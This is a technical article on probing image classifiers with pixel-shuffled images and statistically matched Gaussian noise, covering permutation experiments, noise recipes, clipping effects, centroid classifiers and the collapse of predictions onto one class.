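A fully connected network loses no accuracy when it is retrained on images shuffled by a fixed permutation, because it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Each neuron in its first layer multiplies every pixel by its own weight and adds up the products. With weights (2, −1, 0, 1) and pixels (3, 4, 0, 5), the sum is 7, and it is still 7 if both lists are reversed. Any solution for intact images therefore works equally well on permuted images once the first-layer weights are rearranged to match. Training finds the rearranged solution just as easily, because the initial weights are random and the training procedure treats all pixels alike.

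A convolutional network takes into account which pixels are close together, because it slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, over the image. In a 28 × 28 image, at most 24 of the other 783 pixels can share a 3 × 3 window with a given pixel. After a random permutation, two former neighbours therefore have only about a 3% chance of sharing a window.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, compared the two types of network. The convolutional network (CNN) closely followed the standard VGG16 design, and the fully connected network (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) consisted of only the CNN's last layers. Ivan applied the same permutation to all training and test images. The datasets included CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for which the permutation kept each pixel's three colour values together. The table gives the peak test accuracies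 in per cent.

| Dataset | CNN, intact | CNN, permuted | MLP, intact | MLP, permuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The MLP's accuracy barely changed, as expected from the argument above. The CNN's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNIST, 4.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 31.6 on CIFAR-10. On permuted images, the CNN always did slightly worse than the MLP.

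The permuted digits look like speckle to a person, yet the CNN labelled 98.2% of them correctly. A fixed permutation keeps the link between positions and classes. If a pixel is usually inked in a 0 and blank in a 1, the same is true at its new position. The 98.2% accuracy therefore reflects much more than the histogram, so it cannot serve as a norm-only baseline.

The drop on CIFAR-10 measures how much harder the task becomes for one architecture. The permutation itself loses no information, because anyone who knew it could undo it. When Ivan replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two layers of 4 × 4 filters whose sampling points were four pixels apart, accuracy on permuted CIFAR-10 rose to 62%. Ivan attributes the gain to correlations between distant pixels. But a uniformly random permutation makes all distances equivalent, so the wider spacing should not help by itself. The shallower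 design may explain the gain instead.

Ivan also varied the strength of the shuffle by swapping each pixel with a random one within a chosen distance. Accuracy fell quickly as the distance grew, until it matched the accuracy for a full shuffle. The same experiment showed that colour becomes more important as local structure disappears. Training on a single colour channel reduced accuracy by about 2% on intact images and by considerably more on shuffled ones.

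To see whether shuffling changed the kinds of mistakes networks make, Ivan correlated the confusion matrices of networks trained on intact and permuted CIFAR-10 images, class by class. The average correlation was 0.87 for the CNN and 0.95 for the MLP, and cats and dogs remained the most common confusion. The correlations include correct answers, so two networks that are usually right will correlate strongly even if they make different mistakes, which weakens the evidence that they share a rule. A comparison of errors should leave out the correct answers.

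The MLP results also show how much accuracy on a single class can vary by chance. Under permutation, the MLP's overall accuracy changed by only 0.14 points, but its accuracy on birds fell by 6.9 points and its accuracy on frogs rose by 4. Permuting the pixels makes no real difference to an MLP, so these shifts probably come from random variation between training runs. It takes several runs to tell whether a change of this size in a single class is a real effect.

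### Retraining under fresh permutations

Under fresh permutations, a pixel's position carries no information, so the best possible accuracy is Σₕ max_c P(c, h). This is the formula for the norm-only baseline with the histogram h in place of the amount of ink. The histogram determines both total ink and input norm, so this limit is never lower than the norm-only baseline. It may be much higher, because two classes can have equal ink but different mixtures of dark and light grey.

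The accuracy of a retrained network may underestimate this limit, because the network may not learn the best rule. The tester can get a closer estimate by drawing a new permutation every time an image comes up in training, so that the network cannot memorise one arrangement. For greyscale images, the tester can instead sort each image's pixel values and train an ordinary classifier on the sorted list, which keeps all the information that doesn't depend on pixel order and removes the randomness.

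In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST digits under both kinds of permutation. The table gives the test error (the share of wrong answers) for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each figure comes from the point in training with the lowest cross-entropy, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels.

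| Images | Fully connected | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unshuffled | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| One fixed permutation | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| Independent permutations | 0.497 | 0.460 |

The fixed-permutation results agree with Ivan's. The fully connected network was unaffected, while the error of the convolutional ResNet-50 almost tripled.

The task behind the 0.460 error almost certainly had two classes, because Zhang and Louis describe errors of 0.49 to 0.50 as near random guessing, and the error bound they give with these results is defined for binary classification. If the classes are odd and even digits, or 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, always choosing the more common class gives an error of about 0.49. The ResNet-50 was therefore only about three percentage points better than that, and its best result under other training settings was 0.437. If each of the ten digits were its own class, guessing would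 give an error of 0.90, and 0.460 would mean that the histogram was highly informative.

"Independent random permutations" is also ambiguous. It could mean a new permutation for every image, or one for the whole training set and another for the whole test set. The second version would test a network on an unfamiliar pixel arrangement and reveal little about the histogram. The error bound shows that the first meaning is correct, because it depends only on the architecture and the training set. For the fully connected network, the bound was 0.142 both without shuffling and with one fixed permutation. It rose to 0.532 under independent permutations, which could not have happened if all the training images had shared a permutation.

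The ResNet-50 did slightly better than the fully connected network under fresh permutations, although convolution is a handicap under a fixed permutation. This is probably because a ResNet applies the same filters everywhere and averages their responses over the image at the end, so it can easily compute something close to a statistic that ignores pixel order. A fully connected network has to learn separately for each position that position does not matter. One architecture's failure under fresh permutations is therefore weak evidence that the histogram is uninformative.

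*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* provides useful comparisons for photographs. The task is again to identify which of three collections a photograph came from. Shuffling moves each pixel's red, green and blue values together.

| What the classifier can use | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3 |
| Mean colour | 48.5 |
| All pixel colours, random order | 52.2 |
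| All pixel colours, fixed order | 58.5 |

Mean colour accounts for 15.2 of the 18.9 points by which accuracy on randomly shuffled images exceeds chance. The rest of the colour histogram adds less than four points, and consistent pixel positions add about six more. Rearranging intact patches of 16 pixels reduced accuracy very little, so most of what full shuffling removes must be small-scale structure.

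### Learning from images without structure

All of these comparisons depend on test accuracy, because a large network can fit shuffled training images by memorising them. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) used Inception, a convolutional network that can learn 1.2 million images of white noise in 1,001 randomly defined classes. Nothing connects the images within such a class, so good training accuracy shows only that the network has enough capacity to memorise them.

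Kim and colleagues also cite Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) for the claim that networks like Inception can learn a set of shuffled images but will not generalise to new ones. This cannot be true of every kind of shuffle, because Ivan's CNN reached 57.3% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images under a fixed permutation, where guessing gives 10%. The claim fits much better when each image gets a fresh permutation, because the network then has only the histogram of pixel values to generalise from.

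The closure study used shuffled images differently, training networks on them and then testing the networks on intact shapes. Closure is the tendency to see a complete figure when only parts of its outline are present, as when three aligned corners suggest a triangle. Kim and colleagues compared a network's internal responses to complete triangles (c), aligned corners (a) and corners rotated out of alignment (d). Their measure is s(a, c) − s(d, c), where s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of responses point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive value means the network represents aligned corners as more like a triangle than misaligned ones.

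They first checked the measure on small networks whose rule they knew. A network trained to tell black backgrounds from white ones showed no closure. Another, trained to tell triangles and aligned corners from misaligned corners, showed more closure as the visible edges grew longer. The measure can therefore distinguish a network that relies on brightness from one that relies on the arrangement of contours.

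Inception showed closure after training on ordinary photographs, but not after training on shuffled photographs or white noise. The noise pixels were uniform random values between −1 and 1, so the white noise was not a matched Gaussian control. An untrained Inception showed weak closure, which disappeared soon after training on shuffled images began. The architecture thus has a small bias towards closure, which training can strengthen or erase.

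Kim and colleagues matched small fully connected networks to small convolutional networks in accuracy, but the fully connected networks showed no closure even after training on intact photographs. Two networks can therefore classify equally well but represent shape differently. The closure measure describes internal similarity, so even a network with strong closure may base its labels on something else.

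### Border pixels with untrained weights

Testing a frozen, fully connected network on shuffled MNIST digits has a flaw. Some pixels near the border are blank in every training image, so training never adjusts the weights connected to them. Shuffling moves ink onto those pixels, and the unadjusted weights then affect the network's output.

During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is the neuron's error signal multiplied by the pixel's value. If the pixel is always 0, the gradient is always 0. Neither plain gradient descent nor Adam, a common variant, changes the weight, so it keeps its random initial value. This does no harm on intact digits, because the weight is always multiplied by zero.

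Suppose 80 of the 784 pixels are blank throughout training and a digit has 157 inked pixels, each with value 1. A shuffle moves about 16 of the inked pixels onto the 80 positions whose weights were never trained. If the initial weights have mean 0 and standard deviation s, these 16 pixels change each neuron's sum by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 4s. This is only 0.08 for s = 0.02, but it is 4 for s = 1, which can easily change the prediction.

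The fault can hide the rule that the test is meant to detect. For example, a neuron might measure total ink by giving every trained pixel a weight of 1. On the shuffled digit, it would miss about a tenth of the ink and add random noise in its place. The network might then change its answer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the network does not rely on ink.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, reduces the problem but may not remove it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, an untrained weight still has about 61% of its initial size after 10,000 steps. Normalising the input does not remove the problem either. If blank pixels become −0.4, the gradients of their weights are no longer zero, but they are the same for every always-blank pixel. Training therefore moves these weights by the same amount, and the random differences between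 them remain.

The remedy is to count how often each pixel is inked in the training set and shuffle only the active pixels among themselves. This preserves the histogram and all the norms but still destroys the digit's shape, because the active region covers most of the image. Pixels that were inked only a few times have barely trained weights, so it is safer to count a pixel as active only if it is inked in a minimum number of training images, such as 1% of the set. Retrained networks do not need this correction, because fresh permutations put ink everywhere during training, and a fixed permutation moves the blank pixels to the same places in training and testing.

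A tester can also check the results of an ordinary shuffle afterwards by editing the network and repeating the test. With raw inputs, the tester sets the weights of the always-blank pixels to zero. If blank pixels have some other constant value, the tester instead replaces each neuron's weights for those pixels with their average. Neither edit changes any prediction on the training images. If the repeated test gives noticeably different results, the untrained weights were influencing the original results.

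## Making Gaussian inputs that match the images

A shuffled image keeps every pixel value of the original, while a matched Gaussian input keeps only a few summary statistics. Tests differ in which statistics they use and in whether those statistics come from the whole dataset, each class or each image. These choices determine whether the noise varies in magnitude and whether it still contains any shape.

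### Four recipes

Each recipe starts with z, a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), one for each pixel.

| What the noise matches | Recipe | Where the numbers come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset mean and variance | g = μ + σz | μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all pixels in all training images |
| Image mean and variance | g = m + sz | m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the pixels in one image x |
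| Image norm, exactly | g = (‖x‖₂ / ‖z‖₂) z | ‖x‖₂ is the norm of one image x |
| Class mean and covariance | g = μ_c + L_c z | μ_c is the average image of class c, and L_c is a matrix for which L_c L_cᵀ equals the class's covariance matrix |

"Mean" refers to a single number in the first two rows, so every pixel of the noise has the same distribution, but in the last row it refers to an image with one average for each pixel position.

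In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used the first recipe to make training data, replacing each CIFAR-10 photograph with random pixels that had the dataset's mean and variance. Like the white noise in the closure study, these inputs carry no class information. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) describes Gaussian "clones" that match a whole dataset's average image and, optionally, its covariance. The clones keep the layout common to all the images but also carry no class information, because one distribution covers every class.

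### The norm of dataset-matched noise

A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the average square of one noise pixel is μ² + σ². Adding up d pixels gives

E‖g‖₂² = d(μ² + σ²).

For MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, d = 784, μ ≈ 0.1307 and σ ≈ 0.3081. The expected squared norm is 784 × (0.0171 + 0.0949) ≈ 87.8, so a typical norm is √87.8 ≈ 9.37.

The same expansion gives the spread of the norm. The square of one pixel is μ² + 2μσz + σ²z². Its variance is 4μ²σ² + 2σ⁴, because z has variance 1, z² has variance 2, and the two are uncorrelated. Over 784 pixels the variances add up to about 19.2, so the squared norm has a standard deviation of 4.38. Dividing by 2 × 9.37 gives a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the norm itself.

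About 95% of these noise images therefore have norms between 8.9 and 9.8. The norms of real digits vary much more. A 1 with 50 fully inked pixels has a norm of √50 ≈ 7.1, and a 0 with 150 has a norm of 12.2. Dataset-matched noise never has norms this low or this high, so it cannot show whether a network's predictions follow the norm. A network that relies on the norm should give nearly all of this noise the same label, unless 9.37 is near one of its thresholds. But a network that ignores the norm may also give all the noise one label, for reasons the next section explains.

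The problem is worse for larger images because the norm grows with √d while its standard deviation stays the same. With the same μ and σ, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 values) would have a norm of about 130, still with a standard deviation of 0.23.

### Matching image by image

Matching each image separately restores the variation in norm. If s is the standard deviation computed with d in the denominator (not d − 1), then d(m² + s²) is exactly the sum of the squared pixels, ‖x‖₂². Noise made from the 1 above has a norm of about 7.1 ± 0.2, and noise made from the 0 has a norm of about 12.2 ± 0.3. The tester can then plot the predicted class against the norm to see whether the class changes as the norm changes.

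The remaining random variation can be removed by subtracting the mean of z from each of its values and then dividing by their standard deviation. This gives the draw a sample mean of exactly 0 and a sample variance of exactly 1, so the input m + sz has exactly the same mean, variance and norm as the image.

The norm-only recipe in the third row also separates the norm from total ink, the sum of the pixel values. Its values have mean zero, so their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of ‖x‖₂. For a digit of norm 9.37, the sum usually lies between −19 and 19, whereas the average MNIST digit has a total ink of about 102. A neuron that adds up the pixels would respond to this noise as it does to an almost blank image, but a network that uses only the L2 norm should respond as it does to the digit. Comparing this noise with noise that matches the image's mean and variance shows whether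 the norm or total ink matters to the network.

The tester should match the values that reach the network after preprocessing. Subtracting a constant a from every pixel and dividing by b changes the squared norm to d((m − a)² + s²)/b², which depends on the image only through its mean m and standard deviation s. An exact match of mean and variance therefore still holds after this step, but a match of the norm alone does not. For example, the usual MNIST preprocessing subtracts 0.1307 and divides by 0.3081, the dataset's mean and standard deviation. A digit with that same mean and standard deviation has a norm of 28 after preprocessing, while zero-mean noise matched only to the raw digit's norm has a norm of about 32.7.

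If the network standardises each image, matching image by image restores nothing, because standardisation gives every input the same norm.

### Negative values and clipping

Noise with the right L2 norm still differs from a digit in ways that a network can detect. Most obviously, some of its values are negative, which never happens in a training digit. With MNIST's mean and standard deviation, a value is negative whenever z is less than −0.1307/0.3081 ≈ −0.42, which happens about 34% of the time. These negative values also make the plain sum smaller than the L1 norm, although the two are equal for any real digit. The plain sum averages 102, as it should, but the sum of the absolute values is about 210.

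A tester might set the negative values to zero to make the noise look like a valid image. This destroys the match. If Φ is the probability that a standard normal value lies below μ/σ, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, the clipped pixel has the following averages:

- mean: μΦ + σφ ≈ 0.199
- mean square: (μ² + σ²)Φ + μσφ ≈ 0.0891

Clipping raises the mean pixel value from 0.131 to 0.199, because the negative values no longer cancel positive ones. It lowers the norm from 9.37 to √(784 × 0.0891) ≈ 8.36, because the squares of those negative values no longer add to it. The image's magnitude therefore increases for a network that uses total ink and decreases for one that uses the norm. If the predictions then differ, the tester can't tell whether the missing structure or just the altered magnitude caused the change.

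Rescaling the clipped noise cannot correct both the mean and the norm. Multiplying it by 1.12 restores the norm but raises the mean further, to 0.223. Clipping a different normal distribution, with a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.85, works better and gives a mean of 0.130 and a norm of about 9.3. But three quarters of the pixels are then exactly zero, and about 3% exceed the maximum of 1.

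Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, use the maximum-entropy distribution for random values that must stay within a fixed range. This is the most random distribution with the required statistics. On a finite interval with a given mean and variance, its density has the form exp(−λ₀ − λ₁x − λ₂x²), which is a bell curve with its ends cut off for modest variances and U-shaped for large ones. The distribution for MNIST is U-shaped because MNIST's variance of 0.095 exceeds the 0.083 of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Values that stay in range and have MNIST's mean and variance must therefore cluster near 0 and 1, much as a real digit's pixels do, so for a tester who wants valid pixel values, sampling them has little advantage over shuffling the digit's pixels.

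Clipping has less effect on noise matched to photographs, because their pixel values tend to lie nearer the middle of the range. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, only about 5% of the noise falls outside the range. For any dataset, the tester should recompute the statistics on the final inputs, because saving noise as an image file can alter it without warning. Some conversions to 8-bit values clip out-of-range numbers, and others wrap them around, so that −25 becomes 231.

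### Comparing noise with shuffled images

A shuffled image and an exactly matched Gaussian input have the same mean, variance and norm, and neither has any spatial structure, but their pixel values are distributed differently. If a network responds differently to the two, the cause must be this difference in distribution, such as the share of blank pixels or the presence of negative ones.

*The Randomness of Input Data Spaces is an A Priori Predictor* (2021), which compared several ways of randomising training images, states that only differences in mean and standard deviation remain after each image receives its own permutation. But shuffling preserves the rest of each image's histogram too. For example, the lists (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3) both have mean 1, standard deviation 1 and norm 4. They remain distinguishable after shuffling because only the second contains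 a 3, whereas Gaussian noise matched to the mean and standard deviation of either list has the same distribution.

How much the histogram matters depends on the network's first layer. In a fully connected network, each neuron adds up all 784 weighted pixels. Over many random draws, this sum has the same mean and variance for the shuffled digit as for the exactly matched noise. Unless a few weights dominate, both sums are also close to normally distributed. The network should therefore respond to the two inputs in nearly the same way, so the tester can learn little about the histogram from similar predictions.

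A convolutional filter adds up far fewer pixels. If 13% of a digit's pixels are inked, a 3 × 3 window in the shuffled version is blank about 29% of the time, but a window in Gaussian noise almost never is. A convolutional network can therefore easily respond differently to the two inputs even if it uses no shape.

As with shuffling, a tester with a frozen, fully connected network should fill only the active pixels with noise and compute m and s from those pixels alone.

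### Class-matched Gaussians keep some shape

Noise that matches a class's average image and covariance is no longer a pure control for magnitude. An equivalent recipe shows why. Take the n training images x₁, …, xₙ of a class, draw one standard normal number aⱼ for each, and compute

g = μ_c + Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ − μ_c)/√(n − 1).

The result has the class's mean and covariance, and the tester doesn't need to build the covariance matrix. It is a random blend of real images of that class, added to their average.

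Two classes with the same average image can still produce different Gaussian inputs. Suppose one class contains the left and right columns, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the other contains the top and bottom rows, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). All four images have the same ink and norm, and each class averages to a uniform grey of 0.5. But the classes have different covariances, because different pixels rise and fall together in each. A Gaussian input from the first class might be (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2), a faint column, while one from the second might be (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), a faint row. A network that recognises orientation could classify both correctly.

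The blend also keeps magnitude, because its expected squared norm is the average squared norm of the class. High accuracy on class-matched Gaussians could therefore come from magnitude, blurred shape or the usual location of the ink. To isolate magnitude, the tester can give every pixel in a class the same distribution, with one mean and one standard deviation per class. If accuracy falls to chance on this noise, the network's success on the class-matched Gaussians came from the spatial pattern.

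### Networks early and late in training

Two studies used class-matched Gaussians to find out which statistics networks rely on as they train. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, fitted one Gaussian to each CIFAR-10 class and trained a ResNet18 on samples from these Gaussians. For about the first 50 training steps, this network classified real photographs as accurately as a ResNet18 trained on real photographs from the same starting weights. After that, the network trained on real photographs was more accurate.

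They repeated the experiment with more realistic substitutes. Results with images from generative networks fitted to each class matched those with real images for about 1,000 steps, and results with images from a diffusion model matched for about 2,000. The substitutes stopped matching in a similar order in other architectures, including a vision transformer, and in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet.

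Refinetti and colleagues derived the same progression for a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first line up with m₊ − m₋, the difference between the two average images. They then turn towards S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where S is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class vary a lot. Higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once, affect the direction only later. The neuron's rule remains a weighted sum throughout, but the weights come to depend on finer properties of the data.

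Equal accuracy on photographs does not prove that two networks use the same rule. The Gaussian samples also did not match the images perfectly, because Refinetti and colleagues clipped them to the range 0 to 255. Belrose and colleagues reversed the design. They trained networks on real images for 65,536 steps and tested them along the way on artificial ones, which is closer to what a tester does with a frozen model. For one set, they drew each pixel independently from the class's values at that position. For another, they drew samples from Gaussians with the class's mean and covariance.

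On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked early on the independent-pixel images and later, at a higher level, on the Gaussians. On some datasets, some networks briefly did better on the independent-pixel images than on real ones. As training went on, accuracy on the artificial images fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing, because the networks had come to depend on statistics that those images lacked.

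Belrose and colleagues also edited real photographs so that their statistics matched another class. In their example, a dog with the pixel distributions of the goldfish class is still clearly a dog, but its fur is reddish. When they changed both the mean and the covariance of CIFAR-10 photographs, ConvNeXt V2, a type of convolutional network, assigned over 40% of them to the target class after 1,024 steps. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on noise, because the edited photographs still contained information about their original class, yet the network often classified them by the altered statistics instead.

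A weak classifier, such as the digit network with 20% accuracy, may be at this early stage, but that would not mean it relies on the input norm. A class's average image shows where the ink lies as well as how much there is, so a network that relies entirely on class averages can still fail when the pixels are shuffled.

### Legible digits and illegible photographs

Class-matched noise is a much weaker control for digits than for photographs. Belrose and colleagues made artificial images using only the mean and covariance of each class, while keeping pixel values in range. The artificial MNIST images are clearly recognisable as digits. Those for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, are less recognisable, and those for CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes.

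MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a blend of many zeros still looks like a ring. Aeroplanes and dogs appear in different places, poses and colours, so blending many images of either leaves a blur. Network accuracy differed between datasets in the same way. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on the artificial images declined only slightly late in training, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to how realistic those images are. On SVHN, no network ever did better than guessing on the independent-pixel images.

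In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) tracked how statistics change from layer to layer and found a compatible result for MNIST. Classification depended largely on means and covariances, although the input layer also extracted higher-order correlations. They also built a dataset whose classes differ only in correlations of third and higher order. Gaussians matched to those classes would be identical, so even a perfect classifier would score at chance on them.

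Photographs fall between these cases. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that classifying images requires higher-order correlations. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and a Gaussian can reproduce the gradual changes but not the pattern of sharp boundaries. A network may therefore do badly on Gaussian inputs matched to photographs because those inputs lack outlines, fine texture or both.

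### Classifiers trained on heavily corrupted images

Noise during training can make a network rely on class averages. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of the training images, with probability p, by uniform random noise. They kept the correct labels and tested the networks on clean images. At p = 0.75, fully connected networks still reached roughly 80% to 90% accuracy on MNIST, and 70% to 80% on Fashion-MNIST and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

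Averaging makes this possible. Suppose a pixel has a mean value of 0.5 in zeros and 0.2 over all digits. Replacing 90% of the pixels shrinks the difference from 0.3 to 0.03. But each class had 5,421 training images, and averaging that many reduces a random error of about 0.3 per pixel to about 0.004. The 0.03 difference in the class average is therefore still easy to detect, although no single image is legible.

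For very wide networks and p close to 1, Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the rule that results. The network chooses the class i with the largest score

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ(x̄ₖⁱ − x̄ₖ),

where xₖ is pixel k of the test image, x̄ₖⁱ is that pixel's average in class i and x̄ₖ is its average over all classes. These class averages are the centroids of the title. To this order of approximation, only the noise's mean and variance matter, so Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance would lead to the same rule. Experiments with wide networks agreed closely with the formula when at least 90% of the pixels were noise, and departed from it below that. The formula does not guarantee high accuracy on other datasets, because it works only where the class averages differ enough.

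Tahmassebpur and colleagues first standardised every clean image, both in the derivation and in the experiments that tested it, so the networks' accuracy could not have come from the norm or the pixel sum. The rule depends on whether the ink is where it usually is for a class, not on contours. Shuffling the pixels would therefore ruin its predictions, and moving an intact digit a few pixels to one side could change them too.

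## Why predictions on noise collapse onto one class

Frozen classifiers usually give nearly every noise image the same label, a result called prediction collapse. The label often has no obvious connection to noise, and two networks trained on the same photographs may collapse onto different labels. Several mechanisms can cause collapse, both in classifiers that use shape and in those that use input norm.

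### Response entropy

Response entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its predictions over the classes. If pₖ is the share of test images that receive label k, then

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where a class with no predictions contributes zero. The result is in bits. It is 0 if every image gets the same label, and log₂ K if K classes occur equally often, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 9.97 for 1,000.

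Suppose a ten-class network labels 95% of the noise images "cat" and 5% "bird". The "cat" labels contribute 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.07 bits of entropy and the "bird" labels 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22, for a total of 0.29 bits out of a possible 3.32. The network is in effect using about 1.2 classes, since 2 to the power 0.29 is about 1.2.

Small test sets limit what the entropy of the predicted labels can show. With 100 images, it cannot exceed log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, even if a 1,000-class network gives each image a different label. And even if all 100 images get the same label, the network may give other noise images a different one. If it gave a second label to 3% of noise images, that label would still be absent from about one in twenty samples of 100, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048.

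### Measurements from 2017 to 2022

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, used response entropy to compare people with three networks trained on ImageNet. They converted photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 30% and added independent uniform noise between −w and w to each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. People and networks chose among 16 everyday categories, so the maximum entropy was 4 bits.

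Without noise, people named 80.5% of the pictures correctly, and at w = 0.1 they named 75.1%. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 44.0% for VGG-16 and from 70.0% to 19.3% for AlexNet. At w = 0.35, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were all at chance accuracy. AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the images and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. At w = 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" almost every time, so the entropy of their answers was close to zero. People continued to spread their answers over the 16 categories.

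Lowering the contrast without adding noise also reduced the networks' response entropy, so collapse is not specific to noise. The category predicted most often usually differed between networks and between types of distortion.

The forced choice may have affected which category won. The networks had 1,000 classes, but Geirhos and colleagues ignored those outside the 16 categories and took the category of the most probable remaining class. Any of over a hundred dog breeds could therefore produce the answer "dog". When the answer was "bottle", AlexNet's most probable class among all 1,000 may have been something else.

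White noise alone gave a similar result on digits. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) ran a million noise images through a convolutional network that scored 99.2% on MNIST, and it labelled most of them "8". When they averaged the images given each label, the averages for 0 to 7 looked like faint versions of those digits. Matching real test digits to the ten averages gave the right label 25.8% of the time, so the network had been responding to chance resemblances to digits.

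Borji and Lin also gave several ImageNet networks a million images of structured noise, made from random combinations of small striped patches. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet put all of them in a single class, while ResNet152 used 436 of the 1,000 classes. The noise images were only 32 × 32 pixels, while the networks had trained on 224 × 224 images, so the small size may have contributed to the collapse.

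Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled nearly all noise images "bird". Retraining from new random weights gave the same result, as did other architectures, including VGG-16. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled every noise image "cat". It showed the same bias on real images from classes it had not seen, labelling 93.1% of ships and 91.9% of aeroplanes "cat".

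In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) give the most direct evidence about matched noise. They made Gaussian images with the dataset's mean and variance, then tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 100 images each and four ImageNet networks on 1,000 each. The entropies in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Network | Dataset | Most common labels | Response entropy (bits) |
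| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet40 | CIFAR-10 | cat 100% | 0 |
| DiaResNet164 | CIFAR-10 | cat 77%, bird 23% | 0.78 |
| PyramidNet110 | CIFAR-10 | cat 95%, bird 5% | 0.29 |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | bird 100% | 0 |
| BN-Inception | ImageNet | chain mail 99.3% | 0.07 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | prayer rug 93.6%, chain mail 6.0% | 0.36 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | doormat 98.9%, sandbar 1.0% | 0.09 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | window screen 78.8%, jean 13.7% | 1.05 |

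Even for ResNet50, the least collapsed of the eight classifiers, the entropy of the predictions was about a tenth of the 9.97-bit maximum. Menn and colleagues call the class to which a classifier assigns noise the "complementary class".

A non-exhaustive search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no comparable counts for newer models. Anyone testing a model from 2025 or 2026 should therefore count its predictions on noise rather than assume it behaves like these networks.

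### Averaging over positions

Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, end by averaging each channel's responses over the whole image, a step called global average pooling. In an image of independent noise, every pixel is drawn from the same distribution. An edge filter may respond strongly at one position and weakly at the next, but its average hardly changes from one noise image to another.

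Suppose a channel's response to noise at one position has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The average over n independent positions has a standard deviation of 0.4/√n, which is 0.05 for 64 positions. The pooled value then lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for about 95% of noise images. In practice, neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image, so fewer of them are effectively independent. With 16 independent positions, the standard deviation would be 0.1.

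The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pooled values plus a bias, so nearly constant pooled values produce nearly constant logits. Let Δ be the average gap between the two leading logits on noise, and τ the standard deviation of that gap from image to image. If the gap is roughly normal and no third class has a comparable logit, the network predicts the leading class with probability Φ(Δ/τ), the chance that a standard normal value lies below Δ/τ. Even a small average gap is therefore enough for a collapse if τ is smaller. DiaResNet164's 77% for "cat" corresponds to an average gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and PyramidNet110's 95% to 1.64.

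Predictions should collapse more completely on larger noise images, because doubling the height and width quadruples the number of positions and so halves τ. Dataset-matched noise also has a nearly constant norm, which removes another source of variation.

The same reasoning applies to pixel-shuffled images, except that after a fresh shuffle, every patch is a random sample of that image's own pixel values. Two shuffles of one image should therefore have nearly the same pooled features, but shuffles of two images with different histograms may not. Predictions on a shuffled test set can therefore spread over more classes than predictions on dataset-matched noise.

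Averaging explains why noise images get the same label, but not which label they get. Global average pooling cannot be the only source of this averaging, because VGG16 passes its final responses to fully connected layers without it and still labelled 98.9% of the noise images "doormat". Each neuron in the first fully connected layer sums thousands of responses, which also averages out much of the noise, although the neuron's weights may differ between positions.

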